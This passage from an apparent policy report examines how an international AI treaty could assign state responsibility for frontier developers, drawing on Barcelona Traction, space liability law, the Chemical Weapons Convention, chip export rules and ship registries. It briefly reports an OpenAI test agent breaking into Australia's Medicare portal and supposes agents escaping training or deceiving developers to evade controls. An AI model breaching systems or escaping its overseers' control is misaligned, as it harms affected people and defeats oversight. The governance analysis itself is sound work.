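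The claimant might never see the contract, though. In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to demand the full versions.

Outside AI, the Pentagon already has an effective 15 percent stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and the US government can veto plant closures and some other decisions at U.S. Steel, SAN reported. A state fund could have both a 15 percent stake in a frontier developer and a veto over its major decisions.

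A veto lets the fund block the company's decisions but not choose an alternative. If the company released a dangerous model and the fund raised no objection, the release would still be the company's own act, though the fund's silence might be a failure of due diligence because it could have intervened. If managers instead wanted to halt training after an agent escaped and the fund vetoed the halt, the fund would have used its rights to obtain a particular result, much as the Iranian shareholders did. A tribunal could then attribute the decision to continue training to the state, provided that the fund was acting for the government and not merely as an investor.

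Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because the United States had ordered it to cut off foreign users. The order and the foreign cut-off were acts of the United States. Cutting off American users as well was arguably incidental to the order if Anthropic had no practical way to separate the two groups, but otherwise it was the company's own decision.

At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model after the administration asked it to, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. The request was also an act of the United States, but the delay may not have been, because OpenAI was apparently free to refuse and may have had its own reasons. The United States did not necessarily breach an obligation in either case, since general international law does not require a state to let its companies sell software abroad. The order also would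 not make the United States responsible for Anthropic's other conduct. If one of the company's agents had hacked a foreign ministry a week later, the claimant would have had to prove separately that the hack was attributable to the United States.

### Writing rules for public and private developers

An agency whose rules applied only to companies would not cover the Technology Innovation Institute or any military laboratory, and governments could avoid the rules by moving sensitive work into their own institutions. The agency's founders could prevent this by applying the rules to anyone, public or private, who trains a model above a certain size. They would also need to be careful with exemptions like the one in the European Union's AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity uses them.

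Rules that applied only to states could treat very different situations alike. The Saudi government can get Humain to run a safety test by instructing its board, while the US government may have to pass a law or persuade a private company to run one. If the treaty required only due diligence, meaning reasonable care, the standard would be too low for a government that runs the laboratory itself. If it required every state to guarantee that tests take place, governments would be liable when private companies evaded the law despite competent supervision. A better treaty would probably require governments to guarantee testing by the developers they control and to exercise due diligence over the rest.

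The founders would then have to define control. The effective control test would not bind them, since states can agree on a special rule of attribution. They could presume control wherever a state holds most of the shares or appoints most of the directors, unless the state proves otherwise. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes further by making each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Under a similar rule for AI, claimants would not have to prove that a state had secretly instructed a developer, and governments would have a strong reason to supervise their developers. Home states would probably resist the rule because it would make them responsible for conduct they had neither ordered nor known about.

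### Sovereign immunity

If the agency could fine developers and Humain refused to pay a fine, the agency would probably have to ask a national court to seize the company's assets. Humain might then claim sovereign immunity, which limits the power of one state's courts to judge another state or seize its property.

Most countries now deny foreign states immunity for commercial activities. China moved towards this position with a law that took effect in January 2024. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 can protect a company if a foreign state owns most of its shares, but usually not in lawsuits over commercial activity connected with the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that the state must own the majority directly, not through another company. Humain's protection could therefore depend on whether a court regarded the Public Investment Fund as part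 of the Saudi state or as a separate entity.

Immunity would probably not protect a state-owned developer that sold a chatbot to the public, but it might well protect a state laboratory that trained a model for an army. Even a weak immunity claim can delay a case for years. Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, claimed immunity after it was indicted in the United States in 2019, and an appeals court was still rejecting its arguments in 2024. Seizing assets is even harder, because courts normally protect property that a state uses for public purposes.

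Immunity and attribution also depend on different tests. In an American court, majority state ownership can bring a company under the immunity statute, but it does not make the state responsible for what the company does. A state-owned developer could therefore claim immunity even while the government denied responsibility for it on the grounds that it is a separate company.

A treaty can keep state-owned developers from claiming immunity by having states waive it in advance. The 1969 convention on civil liability for oil pollution does this for ships that a state owns and uses for commercial purposes. The AI agency's founders could write a similar clause for state-owned developers, though a waiver limited to commercial activity would leave military laboratories immune.

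## Which state answers for a multinational developer and its foreign data centers

Humain is Saudi by almost any test, since it is a Saudi company that the Saudi state controls. Private developers can be harder to assign to one country, because their founders, engineers and computers may be in different countries. A treaty that regulates developers through states therefore needs to specify which state is responsible for each developer. Otherwise, every government can wait for another one to act.

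Take a company incorporated in Delaware. It trains its models in a data center in Abu Dhabi, employs most of its researchers in London, and sells access to the models through an Irish subsidiary in Dublin. A treaty could connect this company to a state in at least six ways:

| Link | State in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation (whose law created the company) | United States | The founders may have chosen it for convenience |
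| Headquarters (where executives run the company) | United States or Britain, depending on where the executives work | Executives can move |
| Ownership (the nationality of the controlling shareholders) | Unknown until someone traces the investors | Investors from one country may not hold a majority |
| Location of the computing hardware | United Arab Emirates (UAE) | The host may know little about the model |
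| Location of staff | Britain | Staff can work remotely |
| Place of effects (where the model does harm) | Any country | Often unknown until after the harm |

A company can have two home states, because the term covers both the country where it is incorporated and the country where it has its headquarters. A developer incorporated in the United States but headquartered in London would have an American and a British home state.

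### Corporate nationality

The leading judgment on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a Canadian electricity supplier that operated in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium then sued Spain on behalf of the company's shareholders, most of whom it claimed were Belgian. The judges rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, according to the Court's summary.

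The International Court of Justice (1970) explained that only a company's national state can normally claim for a wrong done to the company. Traditionally, that is the state under whose law the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office. Some governments protect a company only if its management or many of its shareholders are also in the country, but the Court found no generally accepted test of "genuine connection". The company in this case would probably have met such a test for Canada anyway, since it had kept its accounts and held board meetings there for many years.

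Under this rule the developer is American because it is incorporated in Delaware. Its Dublin subsidiary is a separate, Irish company. The researchers in London and the data center in Abu Dhabi do not affect the nationality of either company.

However, the Court was deciding which state may protect a company, and a government can choose not to use that right. Canada had stopped pressing Spain for reasons it never fully revealed, and the Court held that the decision was entirely Canada's. An AI treaty would need to require a state to supervise the company even when that state would prefer not to.

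In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed an exception for companies with little connection to the state of incorporation. Under it, a developer incorporated in the United States would be British if British investors controlled it, its management and financial control were both in Britain, and it had no substantial business in the United States. A large sales office in California would be enough to keep it American. Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, oppose the exception and defend incorporation as the only test.

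The Court also accepted that judges sometimes disregard a company's separate identity to stop people from using the company to evade their obligations. A tribunal might do this if the developer moved a model into an otherwise empty Irish company to escape American rules.

### Private operators in space

Space lawyers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) recounts that the Soviet Union opposed private activity in space, while the United States wanted to allow it. The compromise was Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for both private and public "national activities" in space. A company also needs "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (UNOOSA, *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*).

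The treaty doesn't define "national activities" or "appropriate", though. IISL's *Responsibility in Space Law* interprets national activities as those of state agencies and of persons subject to the state's jurisdiction. But a state has jurisdiction over both its own companies abroad and foreigners on its territory. If an AI treaty copied Article VI, the United States would be responsible for the developer as an American company, the UAE for the training on its soil, and Britain for the work done in London, with nothing in the wording to rank the three.

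For compensation, Article VII instead makes a state liable if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* calls such states "launching states" and makes them jointly and severally liable when they launch together. A victim can demand the whole sum from any one of them, and the state that pays can seek contributions from the others. Liability for damage on the ground is absolute, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

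Canada relied on this convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over its territory in January 1978. Radioactive debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, included in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada sought C$6.04 million of the roughly C$14 million that the search and clean-up had cost. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability, and talks began only almost a year after the formal claim, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal.

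This was still faster than the Trail Smelter dispute, and Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been negligent. But the case was also simple because the satellite belonged to a government, Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs, and the Soviet Union was the only launching state, so nobody had to divide the compensation among several states.

An AI treaty might apply the same test to the training run instead of the launch. The UAE would be a "training state" because the run took place on its territory. The United States would also qualify if a company's purchase of computing power counted as procurement by its home state, but governments already disagree about the equivalent point in space law. The Netherlands, for example, has denied being a launching state for satellites that a private Dutch company operated. Britain might qualify if researchers in London started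 the run remotely, and Ireland would not qualify. The drafters could remove most of this doubt by adding the developer's state of incorporation to the list of states that qualify.

If the model then shut down hospitals in Australia, the Australian government could claim full compensation from the UAE, which would have to recover the American share itself. That would give the UAE a strong reason to find out what its tenants are training.

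### Gulf data centers and American chips

Data centers like the one in the example are under construction. G42 plans a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, within a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In late October 2026, the cluster's first 200 megawatts were not yet operating but were expected to start that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reported that the Middle East has roughly one gigawatt of data center capacity, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning. Those figures include ordinary data centers as well as ones for frontier AI.

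The host country does not fully control these sites, because they depend on American chips. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export-control office, moved the UAE into a more favored group of countries. Different buyers now face different conditions:

- **American companies.** Eight of them, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, no longer need individual licenses to bring advanced chips into the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.
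- **The Emirati state.** Government agencies can receive chips without a license, but the approval does not extend to state-owned corporations, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explained.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42.** Their license-free status expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status*. To keep it, they are expected to become "U.S. companies", for which Skadden quotes a deadline of 10 April.
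- **Humain.** In 2025 the United States approved chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. EnterpriseAM reported that the US government can revoke the Saudi license for a specific product or user.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the UAE also reaffirmed a commitment to match its investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. None of these conditions requires a developer to test its models. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the stated reasons for the July change were mostly diplomatic and commercial, including Emirati help against Iran.

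The rule also doesn't specify what "becoming a U.S. company" involves. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving the headquarters, acquiring an American parent or changing the shareholders, and that Abu Dhabi would probably rather keep its present status than restructure. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become mostly American-owned. Under the Barcelona Traction rule, forming a new company in Delaware would be enough.

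The United States applies a different test to Chinese buyers, based on where a company is headquartered. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its license requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other places, wherever they operate (Wise, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*). The United States can therefore treat the same company as American for one purpose and foreign for another.

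The United States could use its chips to support an international agreement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that states be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. This would give the UAE a reason to supervise training on its territory, but a ban on new chips would not stop a training run on chips it already had.

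### Competing claims, missing claims and rented computers

Suppose the United States and the UAE both insist on checking the developer's next training run. Emirati inspectors ask to examine the model in Abu Dhabi, but the US government, worried about theft, forbids the company to show it to foreigners, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. The company would have to disobey one government or stop training. If the American order also covered foreign employees, the researchers in London might lose access too.

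A developer can also fall outside every country's law when each country writes a sensible law around a different link. The United States might regulate models trained on American soil, while the UAE regulates companies incorporated in the Emirates, and Britain and the European Union regulate models on sale. If a company incorporated outside the Emirates trains a model in Abu Dhabi and uses it only internally, none of these laws applies. Internal use can still cause harm abroad, as it did when an agent OpenAI was testing broke into the Medicare portal. This gap would exist whether or not developers deliberately arranged their business to exploit it.

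Certifying jurisdictions would not by itself settle which state answers for a multinational developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that participating countries ban goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. If the agency certified the United States but not the UAE, customs officials would have to decide where a model came from if an American company had trained it in Abu Dhabi. The proposal's wording seems broad enough to cover the Emirati part of the supply chain, but a court could also treat the model as American.

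Renting makes this harder because one company owns the computers and another trains the model. If the developer rents from Core42, Core42 knows who its customer is and how many chips that customer uses, while the developer knows what the model can do. A law on data center operators would cover only Core42, and a law on developers might not give inspectors access to Core42's building.

Belfield proposed that American companies report large foreign computing jobs on data centers they own. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have to report a large run at its site in Abu Dhabi. Core42, which is Emirati, would not have to unless it had become an American company. Core42 is also expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM. A British developer that rented this site would be using hardware located in the United States and operated by an Emirati company.

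The developer could also rent data centers in several countries. Belfield described 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny of a model. If a run needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer divides it equally between data centers in Abu Dhabi and Norway, each host government sees only 0.8 × 10²⁶. Only the developer, or an agency that combined reports from both hosts, would know that the run was above the threshold. Dividing a run between distant sites is technically awkward, but it is easier to do the first stage of training in one country and a later stage in another.

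A host country may also have agreed not to inspect a data center on its territory. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. EnterpriseAM reported that the UAE is interested in similar "digital embassies". Estonia's databases belong to a government, but a host could offer a private developer comparable privacy to win its business. If responsibility depended on location, the host would then answer for a data center it had no right to enter.

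### Three ways to divide the work

The agency might require four checks, covering the model's safety tests, the data center, the research laboratory and the terms of sale. Its founders could assign all four to one lead state, make every state connected to the developer responsible for all four, or give each state a separate duty.

| Rule | Who checks the developer | Likely gap | Duplicate inspections |
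|---|---|---|---|
| One lead state | The United States makes all four checks | The lead state is lax, outside the treaty or unable to enter foreign sites | Few |
| Shared responsibility | The United States, the UAE, Britain and Ireland each answer for the whole | Each government relies on another | Up to 16 checks instead of four |
| Separate duties | The United States checks the tests, the UAE the data center, Britain the laboratory and Ireland the sales | Problems that cross from one function to another | Few, if the treaty defines the functions well |

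A single lead state is simple for the developer, but it works badly if the state has only a formal connection to the company. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its holding company in Luxembourg and major subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran it largely from London. Luxembourg's regulator could see only a small part of the business. Authorities in several countries closed the bank in 1991 after auditors uncovered massive fraud. The European Union later required a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office. The agency's founders could similarly require each developer to have its headquarters in the state where it is incorporated.

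Shared responsibility suits compensation better than inspection. Australia would benefit from being able to claim against several states, since one might refuse to pay. But if four governments each answer for the whole developer, they might all demand the same documents, or all assume that the United States had read them. To avoid both problems, they would have to agree in advance which of them will inspect, which would give them something close to a lead state. States that launch a satellite together already make a similar choice when they decide which of them will register it.

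With separate duties, each government is responsible for what it can reach. The UAE can send someone into the data center without asking permission, and British officials can interview the researchers. Ireland would have to share responsibility for sales with the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

Dividing responsibility by function is weak when one event involves several functions. If an agent escapes from an internal test, the cause may lie in the researchers' instructions, the data center's network or the model itself, and three regulators could each conclude that the fault lay in an area another regulator oversees.

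Aviation law partly solves this problem for leased aircraft. Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, lets the state where an aircraft is registered transfer safety duties to the state of the airline that leases it. The transfer is explicit, and other member states recognize it once they have notice. An AI treaty could similarly let a developer's home state transfer the duty to inspect a rented data center to the host state and keep its other duties.

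Assigning separate duties to different states and the rest to a lead state is probably the best of these options. The lead should be the state where the executives work, because its police and courts can reach the people who decide whether to stop a training run. For most current frontier developers this would be the United States, which had not signed the September 2026 call for an institution. If the United States stayed out, the UAE could still accept a duty to inspect the data center. But the UAE depends on American chips, so it might hesitate to shut down an American developer's training run.

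## Passing treaty duties on to companies through national law

Whichever state is responsible for a developer needs a law that the developer must obey. Governments have already written such laws for the chemical industry. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in its 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. Many ingredients of these weapons also have peaceful uses, so the Convention has to cover private factories as well as armies.

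### From the Convention to a factory

Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks, but it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. The Convention requires each member to declare plants that make or use more than a tonne of it a year. The duty reaches a company in several steps:

1. The state passes an implementing law. It must oblige people and firms to report the necessary information to a national authority, according to the OPCW's checklist for legislators.
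2. The company reports to that authority, a government office that every member has to designate.
3. The authority sends the state's declaration to the OPCW. In Britain, companies report through a secure online database, as the UK government explained in its annual report for 2025.
4. The OPCW may select the plant for inspection, and the state has to make sure that the inspectors can get in.
5. If the company lied, it answers to a national court.

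The ban on the weapons themselves also reaches companies through national law. Article VII requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and entities such as companies) on its territory from doing anything that the Convention forbids to the state, and to back this prohibition with criminal law. The state must also apply that criminal law to what its nationals do abroad, but only if they are natural persons. If an AI treaty copied this wording, an American engineer who broke the rules in Abu Dhabi would be committing a crime under American law, while the American company that employed her might not be.

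Other treaties on weapons of mass destruction also require national implementation. In 2025, CBW Events, which reports on meetings about these treaties, noted that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires members to take "any necessary measures". But that convention has no inspectorate like the OPCW's.

### The American implementing act

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* until October of the following year. For about eighteen months, the Convention bound the United States while American chemical companies had no legal duty to declare their plants or admit inspectors.

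The Act defines a "person" to include corporations. Anyone who knowingly makes, owns or uses a chemical weapon faces prison, or a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. The president can also stop an offender from exporting goods or technology.

Title III of the Act gives companies considerable protection during inspections. The US National Authority, which is the State Department, must authorize every inspection. An FBI agent accompanies the international inspectors, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably so that companies need not worry about unrelated violations. The owner can withhold consent for any reason or none, and the government must then get a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection. A challenge inspection, which another member state requests because it suspects a violation, requires a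 criminal warrant based on probable cause.

Congress also limited what the inspectors can do. No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory, and the president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Inspectors may not look at research data unless the Convention requires it. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the limits on samples and challenge inspections were meant to protect national security and commercial secrets. Supporters of the Convention objected that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the treaty's basic premises, and that the treaty would weaken if other countries copied the American provisions. They had hoped to revise the bill when the House and Senate negotiated a final version, but Congress passed it unamended as part of a large spending act.

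The Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so the United States could not have joined while formally excluding challenge inspections. The Act lets the president do much the same thing through national law. If he refused an inspection that the Convention requires, the inspectors would not get in, but the United States would still be in breach, since a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

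The equivalent of a chemical sample might be a copy of a model or the logs of a training run. An American AI law that followed the same pattern could require all testing to happen in the United States. It might also deny inspectors access to research data, which includes most of what they would want to see at a frontier developer.

The 1998 Act also makes the US government liable if an OPCW inspector leaks a company's trade secrets. The company has to present a plausible case, and the government must then disprove it. The government can try to recover the money from the inspector's home country, and must impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct made it liable. This liability probably made inspections more acceptable to the chemical industry. But the same liability for a frontier model worth billions of dollars would give the government a strong financial reason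 to refuse inspections.

### Bond v. United States

An implementing law also has to withstand challenges in national courts. In 2006 and 2007 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a former friend who had become pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

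The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* relied on the broad wording of the 1998 Act, which forbids possession or use of "any chemical weapon". The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Bond in 2014. Six justices held that Congress had not made clear enough that it wanted to make local assaults, which states normally handle, federal chemical weapons crimes. The other three thought the Act did cover her conduct but was unconstitutional when applied to it. The majority did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. A 1920 precedent, Missouri v. Holland, suggests that it can.

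A federal law on frontier AI would be on much safer constitutional ground, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty, and that power clearly covers training a model to sell across the country. But Bond shows that a national court can read an implementing law more narrowly than its words suggest, and the treaty's other members have no say in the court's decision.

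### Missing and outdated laws

The OPCW publishes figures every year on how many states have done what Article VII requires. Its minimum covers definitions, control of listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, crimes abroad, a basis for further regulations and a national authority. These are the counts from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025):

| Member states reporting | 2013 | 2024 | July 2025 |
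|---|---|---|---|
| Any implementing legislation | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| Legislation covering the whole minimum | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Full powers for inspectors to enter facilities | 95 | 114 | 118 |

Twenty-eight years after the Convention took effect, 63 of its 193 members still lacked complete legislation. At the average pace since 2013, they would need about another 33 years to finish. Every member except Somalia had designated a national authority, which is easier than passing a criminal law.

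States report these figures themselves, and when a state does not reply, the OPCW generally leaves its earlier status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 states with no reported legislation answered the latest request, so a few may have laws they did not report. Some governments told the OPCW that they had no complete overview of their own rules. Many members have no plants to declare and so do not need powers of entry.

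States have been even slower to update their laws. In November 2019 the members added Novichok nerve agents, the type used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, but five years later the OPCW could confirm it in the national laws of only 82 members. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW.

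### Certifying jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues have made the fullest proposal for governing AI through national law. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of aviation. A country would be certified only if it had the required statute and could enforce it.

As one possible standard, they suggest that each country require three kinds of license:

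- **Training projects** above a certain size, such as 10²⁴ operations. The developer would describe the data, hardware and training procedure in advance, and either the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. The regulator could also control access to the finished model.
- **Developers** that use more than a certain amount of computing power. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
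- **Data centers** above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would report their chip purchases and any customers training frontier models.

The licenses reinforce one another because a licensed data center could not rent computers to an unlicensed developer. The developer would then need its own data center, which would also need a license.

The numbers were examples from September 2023 and are now very low for frontier AI. Belfield estimated that OpenAI had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, 20 times the suggested threshold. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold as algorithms improved. After the Novichok experience, it would be unwise to rely on every parliament to adjust it promptly.

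Besides banning imports from uncertified jurisdictions, certified states could refuse to sell them chips or models. In a stronger version, a state would have to put these restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate. Governments normally prefer to leave costly sanctions to others, but here a government that made an exception would risk sanctions itself. Trager and colleagues warn that this version could collapse if one key market left. They also acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

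Some evidence supports using trade in this way. The paper cites Steven Hoffman and co-authors (2022), who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls below international standards.

It is harder to imagine the organization refusing a certificate to the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, which might persuade those states to join but would also give them influence over judgments about themselves. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would need licenses under the scheme, though the paper does not represent their employers' views.

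### Certification and chip imports

Belfield's proposal, written in 2024 and posted in July 2025, would tie chip imports to certification through a "Secure Chips Agreement". The agreement would be modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states accept limits on weapons and gain access to civilian technology. Members would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add random audits, and later perhaps security features on the chips themselves.

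A customs officer can count chips more easily than trace which model helped to make a piece of software. Chips also have few suppliers. Belfield found that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledged that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

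The threat would work best against countries like the United Arab Emirates, which need American chips, and badly against the United States, whose companies design most AI chips and whose export controls already cover chips made in Taiwan. An import ban on AI products might put more pressure on the US government, because American developers want to sell abroad, but the countries imposing it would have to give up American AI.

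### What developers must already do

An AI treaty would not start from nothing. The European Union and several American states already regulate frontier developers:

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, with the same revenue test |
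| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar to California |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

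OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as examples of a harmonized approach. OpenAI wants a national framework based on the emerging consensus among the states. It has a commercial interest in such a framework, since one federal law would be easier to follow than many state laws.

Treaty negotiators could build on the common features, which are size thresholds, published safety plans, incident reports and fines. They would also have to settle the differences. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below California's. Penalties also differ greatly. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

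Negotiators would also need to add several duties. Trager and colleagues propose requiring a license before training begins, but none of the three laws in the table does this. The laws also do not give international inspectors a right to enter a developer's premises, or guarantee that a foreign government hears about an incident on its territory.

California's law was already in force when Australia's Medicare breach occurred in June 2026. That law requires a report on loss of control over a model only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. It also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent in the Medicare breach read program files on a statistics portal, which probably met neither condition. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services,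 not to the Australian government. A treaty would need to set a lower threshold for reporting intrusions and require the government that receives a report to promptly warn the affected country.

The United States would also need a federal law, or at least a federal guarantee that the state laws will last. Under international law, the federal government could not excuse a missing safety test by saying California was responsible. But Congress can override state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

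### The case for binding only states

The argument for leaving companies to their governments goes roughly as follows:

1. Only states can reliably force companies to obey.
2. National regulators can act quickly against a developer and protect its secrets from rival countries.
3. Governments accept duties for themselves more readily than foreign authority over their companies.
4. An international agency should therefore bind states and let them bind developers.

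The claim about force is largely correct, since even an agency that could fine developers would usually need a national court to collect the money. But a government's power to regulate helps only if the government uses it, and 63 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still have incomplete laws. Defenders of state-mediated regulation could answer that most of those gaps would not matter much for AI, because few countries have frontier developers. That is true of training, but depending on so few countries also makes the system more fragile. The agency might still cover every frontier developer if one-third of countries had no AI law, but it would miss most of them if the United States were the only country without one.

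The evidence on speed is mixed. Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to respond rapidly to violations and to ease fears that an international body would leak a developer's technology. The US government acted fast in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to switch off two models, but that order was an export-control decision and did not depend on a regulator monitoring safety. A government without enough technical staff may be slow to notice a violation. Trager and colleagues would let such a government ask the international organization to check companies on its behalf, while the government kept the power to punish them.

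National law is also slow when the rules have to change, as with Novichok. One remedy is for the law to refer to the treaty's current list instead of copying it. A change to the list can then apply without a new statute, and the OPCW found that some states already do this. An AI law could likewise refer to a computing threshold that the agency revises every year. Some legislatures would dislike this, because an international body would in effect decide which companies face national penalties.

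The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, a large number for a treaty with international inspections. But the American limits on samples and inspections suggest that joining was easier partly because each government kept some control over what it had agreed to. A government that joins an AI treaty for the same reason may weaken it in its implementing law.

Passing treaty duties on to companies through national law can be slow even when governments are willing. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification. The United States then took another eighteen months to pass an implementing act. A treaty creating a direct regulator would also need ratification, but it could avoid the second delay because the regulator's rules could apply to companies as soon as the treaty took effect.

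Certification could avoid some of this delay. Trager and colleagues argue that states need not give the organization specific powers by treaty, because countries would seek certificates for trade. A small group of countries could start and admit others later. In 2023, Trager and colleagues recommended that governments agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but more than three years later no such organization exists.

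If the founders choose a treaty, they could require each state to have its implementing law in force before it joins. Britain did this voluntarily with the Chemical Weapons Convention, passing its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996 and then ratifying. The rule would prevent a gap like the American one, but a government that could not get the law through its legislature would have no obligations under the treaty.

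## Moving to lenient jurisdictions: lessons from ship registration and port inspections

Even if most countries pass the laws that an AI treaty requires, a developer could move to a country that hasn't passed them. Shipowners have had a similar choice for about a century. A merchant ship is subject mainly to the law of its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. The flag state certifies that the ship is safe and is supposed to punish violations, even if the ship never visits that country's ports.

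### Choosing a flag

A Greek company that buys a tanker can register it in Greece or in an open registry, which accepts foreign-owned ships with few conditions about nationality. Critics call the flag of an open registry a flag of convenience. Panama's open registry dates from 1925, according to PortNews' *Marshall Islands overtakes Panama to become No 2 ship registry by tonnage*.

Blueconomy's *La Liberia conquista i mari* explained that the choice of registry affects the owner's taxes, crewing, financing and operations. An open registry typically charges fees based on the ship's size instead of taxing profits, and it lets the owner hire sailors from almost any country. It is also convenient to use. Liberia's registry, for example, has 27 offices around the world, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), and an American company runs it under the supervision of a Liberian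 authority.

Three open registries hold about 44 percent of the world's cargo capacity. Blueconomy and Cyprus Mail's *What the world’s biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026) reports the January figures below, which come from UNCTAD, the UN's trade body. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) reports the September figures, which come from Clarksons Research.

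| Registry | Cargo capacity, January 2026 (million tonnes) | Share of world capacity | Gross tonnage, September 2026 (million) | Change in gross tonnage since end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 446.5 | 17.7 percent | 317.4 | +8.7 percent |
| Panama | 349.6 | About 13.9 percent | 196.0 | −15 percent |
| Marshall Islands | 317.7 | About 12.6 percent | 212.7 | +8.7 percent |

The largest fleets by ownership belong to companies in Greece, China and Japan, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026).

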